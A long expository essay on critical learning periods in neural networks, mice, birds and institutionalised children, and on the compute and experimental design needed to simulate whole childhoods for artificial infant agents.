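How the program repeats a missed experience also matters. Replaying the same morning would be a world reset. If the caregiver instead tries again the next day, she can remember that the first lesson failed, and may be a little less patient.

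## Evidence that the timing of experience matters

Lee and colleagues programmed a sensitive period into their artificial birds by lowering the learning rate to zero. Neural networks can also develop sensitive periods that nobody programmed, as animals do and children probably do. If researchers divided a simulated childhood into episodes, the effect on a sensitive period would depend on whether the period emerged from learning or followed a timetable.

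### Networks that start with blurred pictures

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract in networks learning to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. At first they blurred every photograph by shrinking it from 32 pixels square to 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained every network on sharp photographs for another 160 epochs, or passes through the whole collection, so that all had the same amount of practice with sharp images.

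When the blur was removed from the training images early, networks caught up with those trained without blur. When it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the damage was permanent, and the final error was up to three times that of a network trained without blur.

Blur that ended later also lasted longer, so this result alone doesn't show that timing matters. Achille and colleagues therefore fixed the length of the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. Starting it around epoch 30 did the most damage, and starting it much later did little or none.

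The kind of disturbance also mattered. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels recovered quickly. Random noise in place of the pictures did lasting damage, but less than the blur. The proposed explanation is that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that pictures contain no fine detail. If the same holds for social learning, an infant that spends its first month alone might recover better than one whose caregiver always has the same blank expression.

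Designers of virtual infants may already be running this experiment without meaning to. MIMo's program filters out fine detail while the infant is young, much like the blur. A learner that trained heavily in a newborn's body might never learn to tell faces apart, and researchers could mistake this inability for a lack of interest in people.

In the main experiment, the learning rate fell by three percent per epoch, which could by itself make the effects of early experience permanent. But the sensitive period also appeared, and lasted longer, when the learning rate was constant, so a deep network must preserve those effects in some other way.

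To find out what changes when the period ends, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the network's output depended on its weights. They used Fisher information, the quantity that EWC uses to decide which weights to protect. Its total over all the weights is

total Fisher information = average of |∇ log p(y | x)|²

where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to label y for picture x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This total rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving. Its rise and fall closely matched the rise and fall in the damage that a blur could do.

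Networks normally relied most on their middle layers, but when trained on blurred pictures they came to rely on their last layers instead. If the blur ended early in training, the middle layers regained their importance, but if it ended late, they stayed underdeveloped.

### Why a head start can be permanent

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found sensitive periods in networks whose units only add up weighted inputs, even with a constant learning rate. No unit in such a network can get stuck at zero, so the damage did not come from a technical fault such as units that stop responding. This means that the sensitive periods emerge from training itself.

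One of these networks had two pathways from input to output, like a pair of eyes. Let a and b be how strongly each pathway has learned some feature, and S the total strength that the task requires. If each pathway has D layers and starts with small, balanced weights, then, up to a constant that sets the speed,

da/dt = D × a^(2 − 2/D) × (S − a − b)

and b follows the same rule. The last factor is the error still to be corrected, which both pathways share. With more than one layer, the middle factor makes the stronger pathway learn faster.

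Suppose S is 10 and both pathways start at 0.01. An experimenter blocks the second until the first reaches 1, then lets both learn. With one layer each, the pathways finish at about 5.5 and 4.5. With two layers, they finish at 9.9 and 0.1, and with three, the blocked pathway reaches only about 0.014. Learning stops at that point because no error remains, which is also why blocking a pathway after both have learned the feature changes nothing.

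An infant could have this problem if its caregiver wore a mask for the first month. The infant would learn to recognise her by voice, and when the mask came off, her face would add little to what her voice already provided. If she lost her voice two years later, the infant might treat her as a stranger. In the two-pathway experiments, blocking a pathway didn't change the networks' overall answers, only how much each pathway contributed to them. Ordinary tests would therefore miss the problem, and researchers would have to test the infant with one cue at a time.

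In a second experiment, Kleinman and colleagues showed when early training also harms the answers. They had deep linear networks fill in the missing entries in a 100-by-100 table, which could represent how 100 people respond to 100 things an infant might do. If a few traits, such as patience, explain most of the responses, the infant can guess how someone will react to something it has never tried with them.

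The networks first trained on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then on one built from five. With 2,000 of the 10,000 entries visible, long training on the first table permanently worsened the networks' guesses about the second table's hidden entries, especially in deeper networks. Starting with a simpler table, built from two patterns, did no harm. With 3,000 or more entries visible, the first table had no lasting effect, because the visible entries ruled out more of the wrong solutions.

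Whether an emergent sensitive period does permanent harm therefore depends partly on how much the learner experiences afterwards. For example, an infant could more easily correct an early mistake about its caregiver than one about an aunt it sees once a year.

Finding the end of such a period usually takes many training runs. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, estimate it within a single run by measuring how far the weights have turned from their starting direction:

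distance = 1 − (w₀ · wₜ) / (|w₀| × |wₜ|)

Here w₀ is the list of starting weights and wₜ is the list after t epochs. The researchers scale time and distance by their maximum values, fit a straight line to five epochs at a time, and mark the end of the period when the line's angle drops below 45 degrees. In their main example, this happened at epoch 24 of 200. They found the same epoch when they trained 200 separate networks and compared the results.

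The benefit of training on extra, slightly altered copies of the pictures ended at epoch 24, but Fukase and colleagues did not deprive their networks of anything, so the method may not show when deprivation stops being harmful. The 45-degree threshold is also a rule of thumb from their first experiments. For an infant that learns faces, walking and games at different times, a single angle for the whole network could easily miss the end of one period. The angle could still suggest when to begin a series of deprivation tests.

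### Birds that learn whom to follow

Imprinting is the classic example of a sensitive period in animals. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychedelic Drug MDMA May Reawaken ‘Critical Period’ in Brain* (2019) describes work on geese from the 1930s. A gosling whose mother is missing about 24 hours after hatching will bond with a lifeless object instead. This period is over by 48 hours after hatching.

In chicks, the end of the imprinting period depends on experience as well as age. A chick raised in darkness can imprint later than usual, and a chick that has learned one object becomes less willing to follow another. Achille and colleagues point to a similar effect in cats, where being raised in darkness lengthens the critical period for vision.

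In 2012 Shinji Yamaguchi and colleagues reported that thyroid hormone entering the brain starts the sensitive period for imprinting in chicks, and that injecting the hormone can make a chick able to imprint again after the usual time. Newly hatched chicks also have an inborn attraction to the head and neck of a hen, which guides them towards a suitable parent. Imprinting therefore depends partly on inborn traits and partly on what the chick has already learned.

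A first attachment isn't always permanent, even after the sensitive period closes. Some chicks came to prefer a second object after living with it for long enough, but Cherfas and Scott found in 1981 that the first preference could return after the chicks spent time alone. Researchers who test a simulated infant only while its new caregiver is present might therefore conclude too soon that the new caregiver has replaced the old one.

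### Learning from company in mice

Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, measured social reward learning in mice. Each mouse explored a box with two kinds of bedding for 30 minutes. It then spent 24 hours with its cage mates on one kind and 24 hours alone on the other, before returning to the box for another 30 minutes. Its score is the time it spent on the bedding it had shared with its cage mates in the second test, divided by the time it spent on that bedding in the first. A mouse that starts with no preference and scores 1.2 goes from 15 minutes on that bedding to 18.

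Nardou and colleagues tested whether male mice preferred a place where they had been with other mice, using about 325 animals at 14 ages from 21 to 112 days. The preference peaked at 42 days, around sexual maturity, and was gone by 98 days. Females showed largely the same pattern. Mice aged 42 and 98 days were equally quick to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so the older mice could still learn from a reward, and their loss was specific to company.

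A single dose of MDMA two days before testing restored this learning in adults. The effect began within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and had disappeared by four weeks. It did not occur in mice that received MDMA while alone or in mice that received cocaine. In young mice, the hormone oxytocin weakens certain connections in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. This response was smaller in adults, and MDMA restored it. Blocking oxytocin receptors prevented MDMA from reopening the period.

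Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, found the same effect with four other drugs. The effect was gone within a week for ketamine, but lasted two weeks for psilocybin, three for LSD and at least four for ibogaine. The drugs restored oxytocin's ability to change the connections, rather than making the connections more changeable in general. In a simulation, this would be like raising the learning rate for social rewards without changing the rates for other rewards.

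Age had a modest effect compared with the differences between mice. When Nardou and colleagues fitted a curve to the 2019 scores, age explained 11 percent of the variation. An experimenter who tested three simulated infants at each age could miss an effect of this size.

Other laboratories have had mixed results. Lu, White and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior*, ran a simplified version of the test in five laboratories. Three found a preference in mice aged 34 to 41 days (average score about 1.2) but none in mice aged 88 to 106 days (about 1.0). In these three laboratories, psilocybin did not reopen the period in adults. The other two did not find a robust preference even in the young mice.

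That last result doesn't completely rule out the drug effect. Lu and colleagues gave 2 milligrams per kilogram four days before training, while Nardou and colleagues mainly used 0.3 and reported that the effects depended on dose. But the four-day wait should not have mattered, because the earlier experiments found that psilocybin's effect lasted two weeks.

Misiołek, Chrószcz and colleagues (2025), in *Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults*, found nearly the opposite age pattern to Nardou's in the same strain. They tested mice at about 33, 38 and 43 days old and as adults, and the adolescents formed weaker preferences for the social bedding than the adults did. One difference is that their mice spent three days in company and three alone, while Nardou's spent one of each. The extra days might help slow-learning adults catch up, but they don't explain why adolescents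 did worse.

Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. In The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem*, the neuroscientist Rosemary Bagot points out that simple tests like these are sensitive to the room's lighting and temperature and to who handles the animal. A juvenile period for social reward in mice is plausible, but its dates are uncertain, so a designer who uses them in a simulation should treat them as provisional.

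Early experience can also have effects that appear only later. In *Early Life Social Isolation Dysregulates Social Reward Processing*, rats isolated early in life did not differ from other rats on the social preference index in adolescence, but the isolated males scored lower when tested as adults. Different rats took the test at each age, and the groups were small, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a simulation that ended in adolescence would miss the harm.

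### Children who left institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial that has compared foster care with life in an institution. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, it began in 2001 with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions in Bucharest. The researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to a trained foster family and which would stay where they were. Another 72 children, who lived with their own families, served as a comparison.

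Charles Nelson and colleagues reported in 2007 that at four and a half years, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group, 73 in the institutional group and 109 in the comparison group of children living with their own families. At three and a half, about half of the foster children had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with 18 percent of the institutional group and 65 percent of the comparison group. Foster care also reduced anxiety and depression, but did little for problems of attention and overactivity.

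Later follow-ups were also mixed. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reports that the foster children's brain activity had become more typical by age 12. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that at 16 they were less irritable than those who had stayed in institutions. But *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports that the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists.

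The researchers did not stop anyone from leaving an institution later, and many children did. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children across the two groups had spent between 4 and 100 percent of their lives in institutions. Comparing the groups as originally assigned therefore probably understates the benefit of leaving. Children also dropped out of the study, and 89 of the 136 remained for the language test at about age 18 described in *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*. An independent review, *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, rated six of the project's reports as raising some concerns about bias.

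The Bucharest Early Intervention Project gives good evidence that foster care helps and weaker evidence about when it has to start. The trial randomized which children moved to foster care, but not how old they were when they moved. In the 2007 report, the average IQ at age four and a half was 85 for children who moved before 18 months, 87 for those who moved at 18 to 24 months, 78 for those who moved at 24 to 30 months, and 72 for those who moved later. The groups were small and the later movers differed in more than age, so such results are weak evidence for the two-year deadline that many people have drawn from them.

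If a child enters an institution at birth, moves to a family at age p and takes a test at age T, the deprivation has lasted p years and the recovery T − p years. Children with different values of p who are tested at the same T therefore differ in age at rescue, length of deprivation and time for recovery all at once. Statistics can't separate the effects of the three, however many children take part.

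### Adoption before and after six months

The English and Romanian Adoptees study has the same difficulty and no random assignment, but its children moved to very different homes. It followed 165 Romanian children whom British families adopted after the communist government fell, nearly all from extremely poor institutions, and 52 children adopted within Britain. The Romanian children were between a few weeks and three and a half years old when they arrived. Most had entered an institution soon after birth, so their age at adoption depended mainly on when adoption became possible.

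Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported on them as young adults in 2017. The 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems throughout as the British adoptees. The 98 who had spent longer there had more attention problems, more autistic traits and more indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers. These differences lasted from childhood into their twenties, despite about twenty years in stable families. About a fifth of the 98 had no significant problems at any age.

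Two of the results changed with time. At ages 6 and 11, low cognitive ability was much more common in the group with longer deprivation, but by adulthood the difference had disappeared. Anxiety and depression differed little between the groups in childhood, but were clearly more common in the longer-deprivation group by adulthood. If the study had ended at age 11, it would have overstated the lasting damage to cognitive ability and missed most of the damage to mood.

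The indiscriminate friendliness is the most relevant result for social drives because it concerns whom a child seeks out. It also shows that sociability can be a poor measure of social development. A simulated infant that had never had a steady caregiver might happily approach every adult, and so score highly on a test that measured only sociability.

Six months looks like a sharp boundary in this study, while the usual figure from Bucharest is two years. They can't both be the age at which a general window closes. Six months could instead be the amount of deprivation children can recover from, whatever age it happens at. The cutoff age may also depend on the outcome. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* found that children placed in foster care later had higher long-term blood sugar, but age at placement was not related to the study's other measures.

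John Bruer, a critic of strict age limits, argued in *The Myth of the First Three Years* (1999) that advocates had stretched research on critical periods far beyond what it could support. In his view, such periods mostly concern experience that almost every child gets, such as seeing patterns and hearing speech, and a child who has had enough of it gains nothing from more.

His argument fits the Romanian evidence, which compares severe neglect with ordinary family life and so can't show whether an affectionate home does more than an average one. It also fits the twin and adoption studies Byrnes relies on, in which ordinary differences in parenting have little lasting effect. A simulation could look for the point at which more care stops helping. It could raise groups of infants whose caregivers respond to 1, 5, 20, 50 or 90 percent of their cries. The intermediate groups are needed because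 comparing only the extremes would show only that neglect does harm.

The Romanian institutions also deprived children of several things at once, including good food, conversation and a steady caregiver. A researcher with simulated infants could remove these one at a time. The researcher could also separate timing from duration by copying the design of the blur experiment, with six months of neglect starting at birth for some infants and at 18 months for others. All the infants would need the same time to recover before their tests.

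### What shuffling would do to a sensitive period

A calculation shows how episodes could hide a programmed period. A simulated infant keeps one estimate of how pleasant people are and lives for 400 days, 40 of them warm (a reward of 1) and the rest neutral (0). In one version, its learning rate is 0.05 from day 21 to day 60 and 0.001 otherwise. In the other, it is 0.01 throughout. The table gives the average estimate on day 400.

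| When the 40 warm days fall | Learning rate with a window | Constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Days 21 to 60 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Days 361 to 400 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled over the whole life | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The two infants react in opposite ways to the timing of warmth, but shuffling the episodes makes them look almost the same. A researcher who used only shuffled episodes could not tell that one of them had a sensitive period.

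The designer of a programmed period also has to decide whether the infant's age resets to zero at every episode or carries over. If it resets, a window that opens on day 21 may never open in short episodes, and one that opens at birth will reopen in every episode. If it carries over, the window closes once and stays closed, even if the infant spent most of that time in an empty room.

An emergent sensitive period depends on what the weights have already learned, so resetting the world does not restart it. A single learner that keeps its weights across resets goes through the period once, early in training. If its episodes mix good and bad care from the start, it never gets a long run of bad care comparable to the sustained blur that caused damage in the blur experiment. A thousand newborn learners would all be in their most sensitive phase, but none would run long enough to show whether any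 damage was permanent.

Repairing lost plasticity by giving units new random weights might reopen an emergent period, much as a drug seems to do in mice. A childhood injury would then look less permanent than it otherwise would. No published experiment seems to have tested this in a social agent.

If a simulated infant's sensitive period closed through experience, as the one for imprinting partly does, the choice of caregivers would be critical to how attached the infant appeared. An infant that met a new caregiver in each episode might attach to the first and ignore the rest, so an average over a thousand episodes would show little attachment. The same infant would appear strongly attached if every episode used the same caregiver.

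In an emergent period, enough later repetition may correct an early mistake, as it did in the fuller tables, but no amount will help once a program has cut the learning rate to zero.

Researchers could find out which kind of period an infant has by doubling the number of training updates per simulated day. A period that follows the clock would end on the same day as before, while one that depends on learning should end sooner.

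## What a full childhood would cost to compute

Comparing infants neglected from birth with infants neglected from 18 months requires simulating many childhoods from beginning to end. Researchers need enough computation to run them and have to wait for them to finish. More hardware helps much more with supplying the computation than with shortening the wait.

### Steps in a life

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has 43,200 waking seconds a day, about 15.8 million a year and 284 million in 18 years. At ten decisions a second, childhood takes about 2.8 billion steps. One decision a second would cut the total to 284 million and might be enough for choosing whom to visit, but catching a ball or noticing a passing frown needs closer to ten.

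The table converts some published runs at ten decisions a second.

| Run | Steps | Waking life |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' birds in a white room | 1 million | 2.3 days |
| Wan and colleagues' robots without resets | 3 million | 7 days |
| Doyle and colleagues' infants with more or less attentive caregivers | 10 million | 23 days |
| McCutcheon and colleagues' ant | 400 million | 2.5 years |
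| A full childhood | 2.8 billion | 18 years |

The actual step lengths differ. Doyle's infants made ten decisions a second, so the figure of 23 days is correct for them, but MIMo's steps lasted only a hundredth of a second when it practised rolling. The ant's 2.5 years are the total across parallel simulations, each of which ran for less than half a waking day.

### Waiting for one life to finish

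The caregiver's mood on Tuesday depends on what the infant did on Monday, so the program can't compute the two days at the same time. The wait for one life is therefore

waiting time = number of steps × (world + partners + decision + learning)

where the bracket adds up the time that each of the four takes per step. At 1,000 steps a second, they share a thousandth of a second and a childhood takes about 33 days. At 100 steps a second it takes 11 months. A thousand machines could raise a thousand infants in those 33 days, but none of the infants would grow up any sooner.

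Simulator builders mostly advertise the combined speed of many worlds, which can be very different from the speed of one. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators that run on graphics processors (GPUs). The fastest, Genesis, simulated 131,072 copies of a robot arm at a combined 11.1 million steps a second, with each step covering a hundredth of a second. At that rate, the copies together simulate a childhood's worth of waking seconds in about 43 minutes. But each arm advances only 85 steps a second, slightly slower than real time, so simulating a whole childhood for one arm would take more than ten years.

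Other simulators show the same gap. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.03 million steps a second for a simple pole-balancing task. The household figures come from *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry in a contest where a simulated robot does chores in realistic homes. The humanoid figure comes from the documentation of MuJoCo, a widely used physics program. None of these speeds includes learning.

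| Simulation | Worlds | Combined steps per second | Steps per second in each world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Genesis) | 131,072 | 11.1 million | 85 |
| Pole balancing (CRESSim-Neo) | 8,192 | 2.03 million | 248 |
| Humanoid (MuJoCo on a GPU) | 8,192 | 950,000 | 116 |
| Household robot | 6 | 33 | 5.5 |

A single life may run faster on a CPU than on a GPU. According to MuJoCo's documentation, one of its GPU versions can be ten times slower than the CPU version when simulating a single scene, though a newer GPU version avoids this. On a 64-core processor, the CPU version simulated humanoids at 1.8 million steps a second, or about 14,000 for each of its 128 threads. If a step covers a hundredth of a second, one thread could simulate a lone humanoid's childhood in 23 days. More bodies, and more contacts between them, would slow the simulation.

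The household simulator most resembles the infant's small house, but it is by far the slowest. It runs at 5.5 steps a second, and real time requires 30, so one childhood would take 49 years. A large evaluation used eight machines for about 20 hours and cost about $300, or slightly less than $2 per machine-hour. Each machine can run six worlds at once, so a childhood would cost about $135,000, excluding the cost of learning. A well-funded laboratory could pay that, so the running time is the bigger problem.

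Simpler worlds run much faster. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) reports the speeds of several games on a single processor core. Crafter, a survival game played on a flat map, ran at 320 steps a second, and the dungeon game NetHack ran at 39,000. A childhood of 2.8 billion steps would take 103 days in Crafter and 20 hours in NetHack. Resets took up 80 percent of Crafter's running time, so a continuous childhood without them might run up to five times as fast as the same number of steps split into episodes, and finish in about three weeks.

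Suarez's own games, which are written for speed, run at more than a million steps a second on one core. At that speed, simulating a childhood would take 47 minutes. A simulated house laid out as a grid could probably run as fast, and the infant's network would then account for most of the computing time.

### Adding the learner and the caregiver

Learning can also be very fast when many worlds share one network. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* reports up to 4 million steps a second on one GPU for networks of about 150,000 weights, and 500,000 to a million for networks of 2 to 3 million weights. The largest run that Suarez mentions completed 640 billion steps in 80 hours on six GPUs. At ten decisions a second, that is about 225 childhoods. But the steps came from many agents acting at once, so the run is weak evidence of how fast one infant could be simulated.

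The policy in the household contest uses a bigger network. It took 116 milliseconds to respond in one world and 507 milliseconds to respond in ten, so grouping the worlds more than halved the time per response. A single infant would not get this speedup. At 116 milliseconds for each of its 2.8 billion decisions, computing the decisions alone would take over ten years. The contest policy avoids some of this computation by planning a series of actions at a time, but an infant that did the same would react late to its caregiver's face.

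Besides saving time, parallel worlds can help an agent learn. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) tests agents that have to remember things they can no longer see. Its agents needed 256 parallel copies of one maze and 512 of another to learn effectively. A single infant sees one situation at a time, and many of its successive experiences are nearly the same, so an algorithm that learns well from 512 worlds might fail in one, even with more time.

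A language model would be a natural choice for the caregiver, but it would be slow. In the household contest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot on 14 difficult tasks, with the simulation paused while the model generated each action. The median episode covered roughly two minutes of chores, took about 17 times as long as real time, and cost tens of dollars. At that pace, simulating the infant's waking life would take more than 150 years.

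A designer could instead write the caregiver's routine as ordinary code and call the language model only when something unusual happens. Twenty calls per simulated day, at ten seconds each, would add about 15 days to the time needed to simulate the whole childhood. The code would have to handle everything else well, including most of the physical affection.

### A learner the size of a brain

Estimates of the brain's computation vary widely because nobody knows how much of its biology a program would need to copy. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough. Byrnes has argued for about 10¹⁴. At these rates, the 284 million waking seconds of a childhood would take between 2.8 × 10²² and 2.8 × 10²³ operations. Training by gradient descent could triple the total, since calculating the adjustments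 takes roughly twice as much computation as producing the output. Replaying old experiences would add more.

The largest AI training runs use around 10²⁶ operations or more, and 10²⁶ would be enough to simulate between about 350 and 3,500 childhoods. Companies can perform that many operations quickly because their models learn from many documents at once, while an infant has to live its days in order.

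Byrnes is optimistic that those days could pass quickly. A chip switches about every half a nanosecond, while the timing of most operations in a neuron is accurate to perhaps 5 milliseconds, which is 10 million times as long. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at dividing the work into parallel parts, an artificial brain would still run 1,000 times faster than a human one. Twenty years of experience would then take about a week, though he says the true figure could be much lower or higher.

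Cannell thinks a large speed-up is unlikely for a brain-sized agent on GPUs, because these chips calculate much faster than they can fetch data from memory (*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*). A GPU from about 2022 could perform up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes.

Suppose the infant's network has 100 billion weights of one byte each and uses all of them in every decision. Fetching the weights from memory takes a tenth of a second, while the arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes 0.0002 seconds, so the chip is idle more than 99 percent of the time. At ten decisions a second, the simulation runs only in real time, and simulating the infant's waking life would take nine years.

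Dividing the weights among many GPUs shortens the time spent fetching them, but the chips then have to exchange results at every step. Newer chips fetch data faster, and Cannell expects later designs that place memory beside the arithmetic units to remove most of the problem. Byrnes's figure of a week is best read as an estimate of what such hardware might allow. Cannell's account is the better guide for a large network on GPUs because it identifies which part of the machine limits the speed.

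### When the partners are people

Byrnes points out that live interaction with people would slow such a fast infant down. Even if people worked in shifts around the clock, 5,000 hours of interaction would take seven months, while the rest of the infant's life would take a week. Researchers would probably also need several attempts. Byrnes worries that teams who insisted on human caregivers would fall behind teams who had convinced themselves, rightly or wrongly, that they didn't need them.

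As a partial remedy, Byrnes suggests that ten copies of the agent could each talk to a different person for an hour, and a program could then merge what they had learned into one agent. He thinks this might teach the agent nearly as much as ten conversations in a row, especially if the topics differed.

How well merging works depends partly on how much each experience changes the learner. Suppose an infant's estimate of how pleasant people are starts at 0, and every conversation gives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, ten conversations in a row raise the estimate to 0.096. If ten copies have one conversation each and the program adds up their changes, the estimate is nearly the same, at 0.10. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten conversations in a row raise the estimate to 0.65, but merging ten copies raises it to 1.0, so the merged infant ends up with a much higher estimate.

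Relationships are harder to merge than general knowledge. The merged infant has met ten people but spent only an hour with each. None of its copies could apologise for something another copy had done, or avoid someone after a bad first meeting. Merging therefore suits the parts of an upbringing where order hardly matters, such as learning words, but it would remove much of what a study of attachment examines.

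### Many infants in one memory

A GPU can use its idle arithmetic capacity if many agents share the same weights, because it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. Cannell estimates that early human-level agents will need 100 to 1,000 GPUs. He thinks a cluster of 1,000 could run 100 to 1,000 agents at real-time speed or faster, but only if they share most of what they have learned. Each agent would still need its own short- and medium-term memories.

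An experiment on drives needs infants that learn separately. If an infant with a drive and an infant without it share most of their weights, whatever the first learns will change the second. Cannell suggests compressing whatever the agents have in common, such as words and skills they have copied from one another, and notes that too much of this produces a hive mind. For two infants with different drives, a program would have to compress what they already share without making them more alike.

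He also suggests placing 100 copies of one mind in 100 separate worlds, where each copy would seem to learn almost 100 times faster than it should. This would badly distort a childhood. By the time the infant had 18 years of combined experience, each caregiver would have known it for about 66 days, and it might talk like an adult to someone who still thought of it as a newborn.

Cannell accepts that the smallest useful test world has just one such agent, with a faked population around it. An infant with a scripted caregiver is close to that minimum and is probably the right place to start when memory is limited.

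### How many lives an experiment takes

Infants with the same drive can grow up differently by chance, so researchers would have to repeat each childhood with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the chance events. The memory benchmark used 30 seeds for each result.

Raising infants with and without a drive under both warm and neglectful caregivers takes four groups. With 30 infants in each, that is 120 childhoods, or about 340 billion steps. Small networks have already trained for more steps than that in total. With brain-sized networks, the 120 childhoods would take between 3.4 × 10²⁴ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

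A design that needs less compute would raise pairs of agents with the same seed and a single difference in their drives. But in some simulators, even identical agents would diverge. Zhang and colleagues rolled a simulated ball down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes, using fixed seeds and the same starting positions. In four of the seven simulators, including Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the cubes' positions differed between copies running side by side by more than 4 centimetres on average, although each cube was only 2 centimetres wide. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors, which vary with the order in which the GPU adds numbers and grow with every collision.

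Genesis and one version of MuJoCo gave the same result every time, so the choice of simulator matters for a twin study. Even in those simulators, a drive that makes one twin turn its head a second earlier could lead to a different life for reasons that have little to do with kindness. Using twins can reduce the number of infants an experiment needs, but it will still need a large group.

Tuning a learning algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate and how often the agent explores, can take more compute than the experiment itself. Suarez writes that comparing methods accurately often takes hundreds or thousands of experiments. PufferAI used to run about 200 for each of its games, although its newer default settings work on most of them. If each trial lasted a full childhood, 200 trials would take more compute than the experiment's 120 infants.

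### Choosing the settings early in life

Trying the settings on only the beginning of a life would take much less computation. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) propose this as a rule for judging lifelong learners. They object to "lifetime tuning", the usual practice of trying every setting over an agent's whole life and reporting the best result, because nobody could do that for an agent running a real water-treatment plant. Under their rule, a designer whose agent will live for n steps may try each combination of settings for only k percent of n, then picks one and keeps it for the agent's whole life.

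Mesbahi and colleagues first tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on two tasks with lives of 10 million steps. They set k to 1, which made the tuning period the first 100,000 steps. In one task, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and the program swapped two parts of the agent's view every 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and the rules never changed. On both tasks, performance collapsed after the tuning period. They tried three ways of picking the best settings, and none prevented the collapse.

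Two further experiments had similar results. In a grid world where some items switched between reward and punishment every 150,000 steps, DQN agents tuned on 20 percent of their lives started better than the comparison agents but did worse over the whole run. In the other experiment, the settings for a four-legged robot trained with SAC were tuned on walking. Halfway through the robot's life, its task changed to running, and it learned almost nothing more.

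Longer tuning improved results, and so did most of the repairs for lost plasticity, though no repair worked on every task. Layer normalization did best on the pole task but failed in the grid world. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values worked best in the grid world but worsened the four-legged robot's performance.

*Position* (2025), the published version of the paper, adds that all the algorithms did equally well with lifetime tuning, and that those designed for continual learning beat the standard ones only when tuning was limited. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, found a related problem in networks that learn new categories over time. In more than 8,000 experiments, they chose settings on one dataset and tested them on another, and most of the leading methods failed to match their published results.

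The ranges that Mesbahi and colleagues list for the paddle task allow 960 combinations of settings, and they used ten seeds for each. Testing every combination this way would take 9,600 full lives, but running only one percent of each life would reduce the total to the equivalent of 96 full lives.

For a study of childhood, though, early tuning could bias the answer. On the paddle task, tuning on one percent of a life gave a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the whole life gave 0.0001. For an infant that keeps a single estimate of its caregiver, the weight of early experience halves after about 690 updates at the first rate and 6,900 at the second. Forgetting in a network is less predictable, but settings chosen to make a baby learn fast could easily produce an adult that has lost the effects of its upbringing, and researchers might then conclude that childhood doesn't matter.

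Full-life tuning has a different bias. If researchers keep the settings that produce the kindest adults, they partly choose the result they meant to measure. They could instead borrow Cha and Cho's separation and tune on complete childhoods in a grid-world house that takes little compute to simulate, using drives they don't plan to test. The score should measure whether the adult can still learn a new game and find its way around, not how it treats its caregiver.

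## Testing whether a short run predicts a long one

Choosing a drive because simulated infants behave well in their first weeks carries the same risk as choosing a learning rate that way. Medicine has long faced this problem. Doctors want to know whether a cancer drug prolongs life, but finding out can take years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size, which statisticians call a surrogate. In a simulated childhood, the drive corresponds to the drug, the infant's behaviour in short episodes to tumour size, and the adult's behaviour to survival.

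### When an early measurement can stand in for a later one

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for using the word "surrogate". If W is the treatment, S the early measurement and Y the outcome that matters, the condition comes down to

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

S is a surrogate for Y only if anyone who already knows S learns nothing more about Y from knowing W. Suppose W is whether a baby has the drive, S is how often it reaches for its caregiver in its first month, and Y is how often it comforts her at age five. If, among babies that reached equally often, those with the drive comfort her more at five than those without it, the drive affects comforting in a way that reaching doesn't capture, and reaching fails as a surrogate.

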